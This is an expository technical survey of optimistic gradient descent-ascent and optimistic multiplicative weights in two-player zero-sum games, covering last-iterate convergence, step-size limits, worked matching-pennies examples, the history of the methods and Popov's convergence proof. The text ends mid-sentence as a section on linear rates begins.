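# Optimistic gradient and optimistic multiplicative weights in zero-sum games: last-iterate convergence and the choice of step size

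## Zero-sum games and why the final strategy matters

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors or two-person poker, one player wins whatever the other loses. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA) and optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) are algorithms for finding good strategies in such games. Each takes a classical learning rule and corrects every step with the previous gradient. Under the classical rules, the average of the strategies played approaches an equilibrium, but the strategies themselves circle around it or move away. With the correction, the current strategies converge as well.

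### Matrix games

The simplest zero-sum game is a table of numbers, the payoff matrix A. One player picks a row i while the other picks a column j, and the row player then pays the column player the entry A_ij. Both may randomise. If x holds the row player's probabilities and y the column player's, the expected payment is xᵀAy, which is the sum of x_i A_ij y_j over all rows and columns. The x-player wants this number small and the y-player wants it large, so the problem is

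min over x, max over y of xᵀAy.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x\*, y\*) from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every matrix game has one, and that taking the minimum and maximum in either order gives the same result, called the value of the game. Some games have many equilibria, but *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) notes that a matrix with entries drawn independently from a continuous distribution has a unique equilibrium with probability one. Matrices written by hand, with repeated entries, are more likely to have several.

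Linear programming solves a matrix game directly, but *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) gives reasons to learn a strategy by repeated play instead. The matrix may be unknown or too large for a linear program, and the opponent may play badly enough that the learner can do better than the value of the game.

In self-play, one program runs a learning rule for both players. At round t, the players use strategies x_t and y_t. The x-player receives the vector Ay_t, which lists the expected loss of each of its actions against y_t. The y-player receives Aᵀx_t, which lists the expected winnings of each of its actions against x_t. This is called gradient feedback because the two vectors are the gradients of xᵀAy with respect to x and y. Each player updates its strategy from its own vector and does not need to see A or the opponent's strategy.

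Two measures of distance from equilibrium recur in the theory. The duality gap of a pair (x, y) is

max over y′ of xᵀAy′ − min over x′ of x′ᵀAy,

the sum of what the two players could gain by best-responding to each other. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Since some single action is always a best response, the gap equals the largest entry of Aᵀx minus the smallest entry of Ay. A program that runs both players can therefore read it off the feedback at almost no cost.

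The other measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the equilibrium from the current strategies. It is the sum of x\*_i ln(x\*_i / x_i) over the x-player's actions, plus the corresponding sum for the y-player. It grows without limit as the probability of an action used in the equilibrium approaches zero. If the equilibrium strategy is (0.5, 0.5), the KL divergence is 0.51 at (0.9, 0.1) and 1.61 at (0.99, 0.01).

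The two measures agree in one direction only. For games whose equilibrium uses every action, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, give the inequality

duality gap ≤ 2 · a_max · √KL,

where a_max is the largest absolute entry of A. A small KL divergence thus forces a small gap. The converse fails: if all payoffs are ±0.01, no pair of strategies has a gap above 0.02, however far it lies from the equilibrium.

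### Low regret and the average strategy

The classical guarantee for self-play is based on regret. A player's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action in hindsight. A learning rule has low regret if, against any opponent, its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the regret per round tends to zero.

To show the link to equilibrium, let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies over T rounds, and let S be the total payment, the sum of x_tᵀAy_t.

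- The x-player's regret is S − T · (min over x of xᵀAȳ), because a fixed x would have lost the sum of xᵀAy_t, which is T · xᵀAȳ.
- The y-player's regret is T · (max over y of x̄ᵀAy) − S, for the same reason.
- In the sum of the two, S cancels, and what remains is T times the duality gap of (x̄, ȳ).

The gap of the average pair therefore equals the combined regret divided by T. If both players have low regret, the average pair approaches equilibrium. Freund and Schapire showed that, with n actions and losses between 0 and 1, a suitably tuned multiplicative weights player loses at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T more per round than the best fixed strategy. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.022.

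The last pair (x_T, y_T) enters this calculation with weight 1/T, so the result does not constrain it. Suppose two players of matching pennies, a game in which each shows heads or tails, cycle through the four outcomes in the order heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-tails, tails-heads. Every pair they play is as far from equilibrium as possible, yet after each full cycle both players have zero regret and their average strategies are half heads and half tails, which is the equilibrium.

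### Plain gradient steps on matching pennies

Real learning rules behave in much the same way. In matching pennies, the y-player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so A has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. If the x-player's probabilities are (½ + a, ½ − a) and the y-player's are (½ + b, ½ − b), the expected payment is 4ab, the equilibrium is a = b = 0, and the duality gap is 2|a| + 2|b|.

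The x-player's gradient Ay is (2b, −2b), and the y-player's gradient Aᵀx is (2a, −2a). In plain gradient descent-ascent, the x-player moves against its gradient and the y-player moves along its own, both with step size η:

a becomes a − 2ηb
b becomes b + 2ηa

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies a² + b² by 1 + 4η². The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + 4η²) per step, or about 2% at η = 0.1. At that step size, the pair also rotates about 11 degrees per step, so it completes a loop in roughly 32 steps, over which the distance grows by a factor of 1.87. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. At η = 0.01, the distance still grows by about 6.5% per loop.

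The average of the pairs can have a small duality gap even while the current pair's gap grows. Each step changes a by −2ηb, so the average of b over the first T steps is (a_0 − a_T)/(2ηT). As long as the pair stays inside the square of possible strategies, a lies between −½ and ½, so the average of b has absolute value at most 1/(2ηT). The same bound holds for the average of a. For example, with η = 0.1, the starting pair a = 0.1, b = 0 has a duality gap of 0.20. After 32 steps, the current pair has a gap of 0.39, while the average of the first 32 pairs has a gap of 0.03.

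At η = 0.1 this spiral reaches the edge of the square within about a hundred steps, after which the players need a rule for keeping their probabilities between 0 and 1. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) studied a version of gradient descent in which each player keeps a running total of its payoff vectors and projects that total onto the valid probabilities. This version takes the same steps as above until it reaches the edge. They proved that in any 2×2 game with a unique equilibrium that mixes all actions, and from any starting point other than that equilibrium, there is a round after which at least one player plays a pure action in every round.

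Total regret is nevertheless only of order √T at any fixed step size. The running totals rotate around the equilibrium, and each rotation takes them a constant distance further out. The time for a rotation is proportional to the distance from the equilibrium, so T rounds contain only about √T rotations, and each adds a bounded amount of regret. The average strategies converge to the equilibrium, while the played strategies stay at the boundary.

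Multiplicative weights replaces the subtraction with a rescaling. Each player multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential factor, e^(−η·loss) for the x-player and e^(η·gain) for the y-player, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The probabilities stay positive, so no projection is needed. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that the strategies also move away from any equilibrium that uses all actions and towards the boundary, with some probabilities approaching zero. The result also holds when the players use different step sizes, when the step sizes shrink over time, and for other regularizers, the convex functions that determine how a rule measures distance between strategies. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) adds that in almost all zero-sum games the strategies do not even stay reasonably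 close to the equilibrium.

Both failures have the same geometric cause, which can be seen in matching pennies. The gradient step (−2ηb, 2ηa) is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current point (a, b). It is therefore tangent to the circle around the equilibrium through that point, and it ends outside the circle. For multiplicative weights, the natural coordinates are the log-odds, u = ln(x_1/x_2) and v = ln(y_1/y_2). In these coordinates, each step is 4η(−b, a), and the KL divergence from equilibrium is a strictly convex function with gradient (a, b). The step is again tangent to the level curve, so strict convexity implies that the KL divergence increases at every step, whatever the step size.

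### Why averaging is not always good enough

In a small matrix game, it is harmless if the final strategies fail to converge, because the program can keep a running sum of each player's strategies and return the averages at the end. Averaging becomes difficult when strategies are large or represented by neural networks.

*Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (Lee, Kroer and Luo, 2021) describes the problem for sequential games such as poker. Most successful poker solvers belong to the family of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which relies on averaging. Computing the average takes extra memory and computation, and it is usually not possible with neural networks, because a network's output does not depend linearly on its weights, so averaging the weights of many networks does not average their strategies. Deep CFR, a neural version of the method, instead trains a separate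 network to approximate the average strategy. This works, but training the second network introduces additional errors.

The difficulty is greater still with language models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats tuning a model on human preferences as a game. Each player's strategy is a policy, a language model that assigns probabilities to possible responses, and the payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first player's response to the second's. A population's preferences can be cyclic, with response 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1, so they can't be described by giving each response a single score. An equilibrium policy still exists, and no other policy wins against it more than half the time.

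In this game, the average strategy is a mixture of every model that training has produced. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call the average prohibitive because it requires storing and running every past model. They rank last-iterate convergence as the most important property of an algorithm for the task. The method of Munos and colleagues converges in the last iterate, but for a regularized game, in which an added penalty shifts the equilibrium. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, apply OMWU to the preference game to avoid that shift.

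The final strategy matters for reasons beyond the computing resources that averaging requires. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, note that agents who learn while playing for real should eventually draw their actions from an optimal strategy, whereas an average strategy may be one that no agent ever plays. If the strategies themselves converge, they also cannot cycle or behave chaotically. Researchers often use these algorithms in non-convex problems too, where averaging the iterates is not an option.

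### Kinds of convergence and kinds of rate

An iterate is the pair of strategies that an algorithm holds at a given step. Three of them matter here:

- The last iterate is the pair at the current step.
- The average iterate is the mean of all the pairs so far.
- The best iterate is the pair closest to equilibrium among all those visited.

In the matching pennies run above, the last iterate after 32 steps had a duality gap of 0.39, while the average of the iterates had a gap of 0.03. The best iterate, meaning the one with the smallest gap, was the starting point, at 0.20. A guarantee that holds for the last iterate at every step also holds for the best iterate, but the reverse is not true, because an algorithm may pass close to the equilibrium and then move away. The user then has to monitor the gap and save the best pair of strategies.

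Convergence is linear if the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The error then falls exponentially, and the name comes from the straight line this makes on a logarithmic plot. An error of 0.9^T drops below one in a million after 132 steps, while an error of 1/T takes a million steps to get that small and an error of 1/√T takes a trillion.

Such comparisons are fair only if the constants are comparable. A rate is uniform if it holds with the same constant for all games of a given size and payoff range. OGDA has a uniform rate. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) notes that the duality gap of OGDA's last iterate falls like 1/√T, with a constant that depends only on the numbers of actions and the largest payoff.

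A game-dependent rate also holds for every game in its class, but its constants vary from game to game and can be arbitrarily bad. Some papers call such a rate universal, a term easily confused with uniform. The linear rate known for OMWU in 2025 is game-dependent. In games whose equilibrium uses every action, the bound after T steps has the form C · e^(−T/C), where C is at least of the order of e^(1/p_min) and p_min is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. In matching pennies, p_min is ½ and e^(1/p_min) is about 7. If the equilibrium's least likely action has probability 5%, e^(1/p_min) is about 485 million, and with C of that size the bound stays above 1 for nearly ten billion steps.

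## The two optimistic updates and why they stop the cycling

In plain gradient play, each player reacts to the opponent's current strategy while the opponent is already moving to another one. An optimistic player instead reacts to a forecast of its next gradient. Let g_t = Ay_t be the x-player's gradient and h_t = Aᵀx_t the y-player's. If the next change in the x-player's gradient is like the last one, the next gradient will be g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1}), or 2g_t − g_{t−1}, so the x-player steps along this vector instead of g_t. The y-player forecasts its gradient the same way from h_t and h_{t−1}.

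### The updates as two sequences

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-Point Optimization*, write both methods with two strategies per player: a base point, marked with a hat, and the strategy that the player actually uses. OGDA starts from any pair (x_0, y_0), sets x̂_1 = x_0 and ŷ_1 = y_0, and repeats these steps for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Make a trial step from the base point with the old gradient: x_t = Π(x̂_t − ηg_{t−1}) and y_t = Π(ŷ_t + ηh_{t−1}).
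2. Play (x_t, y_t) and compute the new gradients g_t = Ay_t and h_t = Aᵀx_t.
3. Move the base point with the new gradient: x̂_{t+1} = Π(x̂_t − ηg_t) and ŷ_{t+1} = Π(ŷ_t + ηh_t).

The last iterate is the played pair (x_t, y_t). The program has to compute both gradients before either player moves. If the y-player instead responds to the x-player's new strategy, the method is alternating and has different convergence conditions. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) analyses this case separately.

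Π(v) is the projection of v onto the valid strategies, meaning the closest vector whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. Each entry of Π(v) is the matching entry of v minus a number τ, or zero if the result is negative, with the same τ for every entry, chosen so that the total is one. If u_1 ≥ … ≥ u_n are the sorted entries of v and τ_k = (u_1 + … + u_k − 1)/k, then τ equals τ_k for the largest k with u_k > τ_k. For v = (0.7, 0.5, −0.1), this gives k = 2 and τ = 0.1, so the projection is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The sort takes on the order of n log n operations.

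In a dense game, the projections add little computation to a step. With 1,000 actions per player, the products Ay and Aᵀx take a million multiplications each. Each of the four projections sorts 1,000 numbers, which takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, or 40,000 for all four.

OMWU has the same three steps, but rescales the probabilities instead of subtracting and projecting. For the x-player,

x_{t,i} ∝ x̂_{t,i} · e^(−η·g_{t−1,i}), and then x̂_{t+1,i} ∝ x̂_{t,i} · e^(−η·g_{t,i}),

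where ∝ means that the player divides by the total at the end. The y-player uses h and a plus sign. Every starting probability must be positive, because multiplication can never revive a zero, and the usual start is the uniform distribution.

Wei and colleagues also write both methods as a single rule, optimistic mirror descent. Each update picks the strategy x that minimises η·gᵀx + D(x, x̂), where D measures the distance of x from the base point x̂. Choosing D to be half the squared length of x − x̂ gives OGDA, and choosing the KL divergence of x from x̂ gives OMWU.

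### The one-line form

Many papers have no base point and write a single update. Without constraints, the two versions of OGDA agree. The trial step gives x_t = x̂_t − ηg_{t−1}, so x̂_t = x_t + ηg_{t−1}. The next played strategy is x̂_t − 2ηg_t, since the base point moves by −ηg_t and the following trial step subtracts ηg_t again. Substituting for x̂_t gives

x_{t+1} = x_t − η(2g_t − g_{t−1}).

For OMWU, the same calculation works on the logarithms of the probabilities. Dividing by the total subtracts one constant from all the logarithms, and the next division cancels it. Hence

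x_{t+1,i} ∝ x_{t,i} · e^(−η(2g_t − g_{t−1})_i),

with the opposite sign in the exponent for the y-player. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, proves the equivalence for OMWU in full, including the start. Papers initialise the one-line form in different ways, for example by taking the missing gradient as zero or by making one ordinary step first. Any two starting strategies with all probabilities positive correspond to some start of the two-sequence form, so these differences don't affect whether the method converges.

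In projected OGDA, the two-sequence and one-line forms can give different results, because the projection can discard part of a step. Suppose a player has two actions, the base point gives the first action probability 0.98, and the old gradient pushes this up by 0.05. In the two-sequence form, the trial step stops at 1. If the new gradient pushes up by only 0.01, the base point moves to 0.99 and the next trial step again ends at 1. The one-line form, followed by a projection, gives 1 + 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.97. This subtracts the whole earlier push of 0.05, although only 0.02 of it moved the trial point. Orabona credits the one-line form, which uses one projection, to Malitsky (2015). Wei and colleagues proved their results for the two-sequence form, which uses two, so a program that relies on those guarantees should use that form.

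### Follow-the-regularized-leader

A third way to write these methods starts from the sum of all past gradients, G_t = g_1 + … + g_t. Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) picks the strategy that would have done best so far, with a regularizer R to keep it from jumping between extremes. Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, introduced an optimistic version that counts the latest gradient once more as a forecast:

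x_{t+1} = the x that minimises (G_t + g_t)ᵀx + R(x)/η.

With negative entropy as R, this is OMWU again. Starting from the uniform distribution, the solution is x_{t+1,i} ∝ e^(−η(G_t + g_t)_i), and dividing it by the formula for x_t gives the one-line update. The solution formula is also a good way to code OMWU, because the program stores a running sum and never has to multiply tiny probabilities. In a simulation by Cai and colleagues, run with 1,000 digits of precision, one action's probability came within e^(−50) of 1, leaving at most e^(−50) for the others. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, a probability below about e^(−745) becomes zero, and the one-line update then keeps it at zero.

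If R is half the squared length, optimistic FTRL projects −η(G_t + g_t) onto the set of valid strategies. This matches OGDA only until a constraint binds, because OGDA stores a base point that is itself a valid strategy, while FTRL stores a sum that can go far outside the valid range. Suppose the first action starts at probability 0.5, each gradient pushes it up by 0.05 for 100 rounds, and then the gradients reverse. OGDA's base point is at 1 by then, so after one reversed gradient the player uses the action with probability 0.90. FTRL's total has reached 5.5, so its strategy doesn't change until the 90th reversed gradient. OMWU keeps the same kind of sum in the exponents of its probabilities, which can make it very slow.

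### Matching pennies by hand

Let η = 0.25, and let the players start by showing heads with probability 0.6 (x) and 0.5 (y), so the deviations from one half are a = 0.1 and b = 0. A plain step lowers a by 0.5b and raises b by 0.5a. An optimistic step uses forecasts of b and a instead of their current values.

- **Step 1.** No earlier gradient exists, so the forecast equals the current value and the step is a plain one. It gives a = 0.1 and b = 0 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.05.
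- **Step 2.** The forecast for b is 2 · 0.05 − 0 = 0.10, and for a it is 2 · 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.10. The new pair is a = 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 and b = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.
- **Step 3.** The forecast for b is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, and for a it is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. The new pair is a = 0.05 − 0.075 = −0.025 and b = 0.10.

In the third step the y-player stops moving because the forecast accounts for the fall in a. The plain rule would push b up further, since a is still positive. The table continues the run and compares it with plain gradient steps from the same start.

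| Step | OGDA: heads (x, y) | Duality gap | Plain: heads (x, y) | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.600, 0.500 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.550 | 0.30 | 0.600, 0.550 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.550, 0.600 | 0.30 | 0.575, 0.600 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.475, 0.600 | 0.25 | 0.525, 0.638 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.516, 0.519 | 0.07 | 0.477, 0.196 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.499, 0.501 | 0.004 | outside the valid range since step 16 | – |

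OGDA's gap also rises at first, so you can't tell much from the first few steps about whether a run will converge. OMWU with the same η moves more slowly here. After three steps, the players' probabilities of heads are 0.570 and 0.569, and the gap is 0.28.

### Why the correction damps the rotation

An optimistic step is a plain step plus a correction. Writing α for 2η, the x-player's step in matching pennies is

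−αb_t − α(b_t − b_{t−1}).

The plain part, −αb_t, is the x-player's part of the tangential move that carries the pair outside its circle. For small α, this move increases the distance from the equilibrium by a fraction of about α²/2 per step. The y-player's last step, b_t − b_{t−1}, is roughly αa, so the x-player's correction is about −α²a. By the same reasoning, the y-player's correction is about −α²b. Together the corrections move the pair straight towards the equilibrium by α² times the distance. This is twice the outward drift, so the pair ends up closer by a fraction of about α²/2 per step.

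The exact result needs a little algebra. Combine the two deviations into one complex number, z = b + ia, where i is the square root of −1. A plain step multiplies z by 1 − iα, whose absolute value is greater than 1. The optimistic step is

z_{t+1} = (1 − 2iα)z_t + iα·z_{t−1}.

Solutions of the form z_t = λ^t require

λ² − (1 − 2iα)λ − iα = 0.

In the formula for the roots, the expression under the square root is (1 − 2iα)² + 4iα. The imaginary parts cancel and leave 1 − 4α², so

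λ = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4α²)) − iα.

For α up to ½, the larger root satisfies |λ|² = (1 + √(1 − 4α²))/2, which is less than 1 for every positive α. The pair still rotates, but each turn brings it closer to the equilibrium. Above ½, the square root is imaginary, and the larger root satisfies |λ|² = 2α² + α√(4α² − 1). This rises with α and reaches 1 at α = 1/√3, or about 0.577, beyond which the method diverges.

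The formulas also apply to larger games. Any payoff matrix splits into pairs of directions, one for each player, that interact only with each other. The strength of each interaction is a singular value σ of the matrix, and α = ησ. Matching pennies with payoffs of ±1 has σ = 2. In *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, de Montbrun and Renault (2022) proved for every matrix that these factors give the exact speed when the players' vectors are unconstrained. They use the name "matching pennies" for the game with payoff xy, where σ = 1, so their step sizes for it are twice as large as those here.

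| α = ησ | η in matching pennies | Factor per step | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.9987 | 1,835 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9949 | 454 |
| 1/8 | 0.0625 | 0.9920 | 288 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.9659 | 66 |
| 1/3 | 0.167 | 0.9342 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7071 | 7 |
| 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.9258 | 30 |
| 0.57 | 0.285 | 0.9807 | 118 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0574 | diverges |

For small α, a tenfold reduction in distance takes about 4.6/α² steps, so halving η quadruples the number of steps. Convergence also slows sharply just below the limit. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.57 increases the count from 7 to 118, and at 0.6 the error grows by almost 6% per step. The count of 7 holds only in the long run. At α = 0.5 the two roots coincide, which adds a factor proportional to t, and the first tenfold reduction in the run above takes 14 steps.

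When a matrix has several singular values, the same η applies to all of them. The largest limits the step size to η < 1/(√3·σ_max), and at small step sizes the smallest non-zero one determines the speed of convergence. In an example by de Montbrun and Renault with singular values 1 and 2, the best step size is about 0.28, which gives α values of 0.28 and 0.56. The error is then multiplied by 0.956 per step, so a tenfold reduction takes about 51 steps. With a step size chosen for it alone, either direction could reach a factor of 0.707.

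Strategies in a matrix game must be probability vectors, but the calculation still describes OGDA near an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. As long as no probability reaches zero, the projection only subtracts the mean of the gradient's entries from each entry. The relevant singular values are then those of the payoff matrix after subtracting each row's mean from that row and then each column's mean from that column.

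Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, OMWU follows the same equation, but α is η instead of 2η. The log-odds u and v change by −4η times the forecast of b and 4η times the forecast of a. Close to the equilibrium, a is about u/4 and b is about v/4, so the factors of 4 cancel. At η = 0.25, OMWU takes about 66 steps in the long run to reduce the distance to equilibrium tenfold, while OGDA takes about 7.

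### Extragradient

The older extragradient method, published by Korpelevich in 1976, also stops the rotation. It takes a trial step from the current pair, computes the gradients there, then returns to the current pair and takes the real step with those gradients. Each step requires two gradient evaluations per player and, as *ReLOAD* (2023) points out, two projections, which makes the method hard to scale. OGDA reuses the gradient from the previous trial point to take its trial step, so it needs only one new evaluation per player.

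In the rotation model, each extragradient step multiplies z by 1 − α² − iα, whose squared absolute value is 1 − α² + α⁴, so the method converges for every positive α below 1, a wider range than OGDA's. For small α, the two methods make nearly the same progress per step. At α = 0.1, extragradient takes 463 steps to cut the error tenfold and OGDA takes 454, but extragradient evaluates each player's gradient twice per step, for a total of 926 evaluations per player.

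The comparison can also favour extragradient. Zhang and Yu let the trial step and the real step have different sizes and tuned both. When κ, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, is large, the best factor per step is about 1 − 2/κ² for extragradient and 1 − 1/(6κ²) for simultaneous OGDA. Extragradient therefore needs about a twelfth as many steps and a sixth as many gradient evaluations. However, the optimum combines a very small real step with a very long trial step, which is possible only because their players have no constraints. In a matrix game, such a trial step would hit the boundary.

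Extragradient has another drawback for players who learn during actual play. Wei and colleagues note that it doesn't fit a repeated game in which each round gives one gradient, and that its regret against a hostile opponent can grow linearly with the number of rounds. OGDA and OMWU keep their low regret.

Papers in this literature use the same names for different methods. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) uses "optimistic mirror descent" for the method with two gradient evaluations per step, and *ReLOAD* warns that authors apply "optimistic gradient" to extragradient and to all its variants that need fewer gradient evaluations. *On the convergence of single-call stochastic extra-gradient methods* (2019) separates three of these variants: past extragradient, which is the two-sequence OGDA above, reflected gradient and optimistic gradient. The three are identical when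 there are no constraints. The safest way to identify a method is to count its gradient evaluations per step and check where it projects. Step sizes also need checking, because Zhang and Yu's α is the coefficient of the latest gradient, which is 2η in the notation used here.

### Where the methods came from

Orabona traces OGDA to a 1980 paper by L. D. Popov, who presented it as a modification of an earlier saddle-point method and proved that its last iterate converges when the step size is fixed and small. The result was not widely known. Later researchers rediscovered the method and for some time proved only weaker results.

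The rediscovery began in online learning, with the question of how much a learner gains from guessing the next gradient. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, studied mirror descent with an arbitrary guess M_t and bounded the total regret by

R²/η + (η/2) · (the sum of ‖g_t − M_t‖²),

where R² bounds the distance from the starting point to the comparison strategy. The learner pays only for errors in the guess. Earlier work by Chiang and colleagues (2012) had used the previous gradient as M_t. This is a good guess in self-play, because an opponent who takes small steps changes the gradient only slightly. A fresh gradient at the base point gives Mirror Prox instead, a generalisation of extragradient.

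Rakhlin and Sridharan applied the idea to matrix games to settle an open question. An existing algorithm brought the average strategies to equilibrium at a rate of about 1/T, but it required the players to interleave their rounds in a complicated way. They showed that multiplicative weights achieves such a rate with "a factor 2 in front of the latest loss vector", a modification that gives OMWU. To protect against an uncooperative opponent, they adapted the step size during play and mixed in a small amount of the uniform distribution.

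Syrgkanis and colleagues extended the analysis to games with many players and isolated the property that makes it work. For two players with n actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, their bound on the x-player's regret under OMWU is

(ln n)/η + η · (the sum of ‖g_t − g_{t−1}‖²) − (1/(4η)) · (the sum of ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖²).

Neither player's gradient can change by more than the other's strategy does. At η = ½ the last two coefficients are equal, so when the players' regrets are added, each player's positive sum cancels against the other's negative sum, leaving 4 ln n however long the game lasts. The average strategies then have a duality gap of at most 4 ln n / T. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.0009, compared with 0.043 for plain multiplicative weights. Syrgkanis and colleagues also allowed other forecasts, such as the mean of the last few gradients or an average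 that discounts older ones.

These results concern averages. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) turned attention to the last iterate. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network, the generator, produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish them from real data, so training is a zero-sum game between the two. In a small test, the generator only had to learn the mean of a normal distribution, which makes the game bilinear, like a matrix game without constraints. Gradient steps without optimism ended up cycling around the answer, even with momentum or a gradient penalty, while the optimistic steps converged. In larger experiments, the optimistic method learned distributions of DNA sequences more accurately than variants of gradient descent. An optimistic version of Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, generated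 images that scored better than those from ordinary Adam.

De Montbrun and Renault call this the first paper on the last iterate of OGDA, but Popov's came earlier. The later paper's theorem is also weaker than Popov's, because it guarantees only that the players reach a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The size of that neighbourhood depends on η, so a more accurate answer requires a smaller step size. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proved that, for unconstrained games with an invertible payoff matrix, the error falls exponentially at a step size that does not depend on the desired accuracy.

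## What is proved, and at which step sizes

The rotation model gives exact speeds, but only for players without constraints or close to an equilibrium that uses every action. A general theorem must also cover probabilities that reach zero, actions that the equilibrium leaves out, and games with many equilibria. Nearly all the proofs define a potential, the distance to equilibrium plus a small correction for the last forecast error, and show that it falls at every step by an amount that depends on how far the strategies moved. The potential can't go below zero, so the moves must shrink to zero.

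It remains to show that players who have almost stopped moving are close to an equilibrium. This is true for OGDA and leads to convergence rates. An OMWU player can almost stop moving when one of its probabilities is tiny, even far from an equilibrium, so the theorems about OMWU came later and are weaker.

Some notation keeps the formulas short. Let z_t = (x_t, y_t) be the played pair and ẑ_t the pair of base points. Let F(z) = (Ay, −Aᵀx), so that both players step along −F. The Lipschitz constant L is a number with

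‖F(z) − F(w)‖ ≤ L‖z − w‖ for all pairs z and w.

If ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, L is the largest singular value of A. Most of the OGDA theorems also cover smooth convex-concave problems, which replace xᵀAy with a function f(x, y) that is convex in x and concave in y. F(z) then consists of the gradient of f in x and the negative of its gradient in y, and "smooth" means that a finite L exists.

### Popov's proof for OGDA

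Orabona reproduces Popov's 1980 proof, which covers smooth convex-concave problems on any closed convex strategy sets, for every step size below 1/(3L). The proof relies on one fact about projections: if p = Π(v) is the projection of v onto a closed convex set, then (v − p)·(w − p) ≤ 0 for every w in the set.

1. The base point moves to ẑ_{t+1} = Π(ẑ_t − ηF(z_t)). The projection fact with w = u gives

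   ‖ẑ_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖ẑ_t − u‖² − ‖ẑ_{t+1} − ẑ_t‖² − 2ηF(z_t)·(ẑ_{t+1} − u).

2. Because u is an equilibrium, F(z_t)·(z_t − u) ≥ 0. In a matrix game this product is x_tᵀAy\* − x\*ᵀAy_t, and the first term is at least the value of the game while the second is at most the value. The inequality therefore still holds with z_t in place of u in its last term.

3. The trial step was a projection too, z_t = Π(ẑ_t − ηF(z_{t−1})). The projection fact with w = ẑ_{t+1} turns the inequality into

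   ‖ẑ_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖ẑ_t − u‖² − ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_t‖² − ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖² + 2η(F(z_{t−1}) − F(z_t))·(ẑ_{t+1} − z_t).

   Only the last term can increase the distance, and it contains nothing but the forecast error.

4. The forecast error is at most L‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖, which is at most L(‖z_t − ẑ_t‖ + ‖ẑ_t − z_{t−1}‖). Since 2ab ≤ a² + b², the last term is at most

   ηL(2‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_t‖² + ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖² + ‖ẑ_t − z_{t−1}‖²).

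5. Define the potential Φ_t = ‖ẑ_t − u‖² + ηL‖ẑ_t − z_{t−1}‖². Collecting terms gives

   Φ_{t+1} ≤ Φ_t − (1 − 3ηL)‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_t‖² − (1 − ηL)‖z_t − ẑ_t‖².

   Both coefficients are positive exactly when η < 1/(3L).

6. The squared moves therefore have a finite sum, and the moves shrink to zero. The base points stay in a bounded region, so some subsequence of them converges to a pair z̄. In the limit, the update becomes z̄ = Π(z̄ − ηF(z̄)). A gradient step from z̄, projected back, returns to z̄, and this happens only at an equilibrium.

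7. The inequality holds for every equilibrium u, so it holds for u = z̄. Measured from z̄, the potential never rises, and along the subsequence it becomes arbitrarily small. It therefore tends to zero, and the whole sequence converges to z̄.

The last step allows for games with many equilibria. The players don't need to know in advance which one they will converge to, because the potential falls with respect to every equilibrium.

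The step-size limit of 1/(3L) is conservative. In the rotation model, OGDA converges for step sizes up to 1/(√3·L), or about 0.58/L. The gap comes from the fourth step of Popov's proof, which bounds a product by a sum of squares and allows for the forecast error pointing in the worst direction at every iteration.

### A linear rate for OGDA

Popov's proof has no rate, because nothing in it stops the players from slowing down far from equilibrium. To get one, Wei and colleagues bound the moves from below. Define the slope at a pair z as

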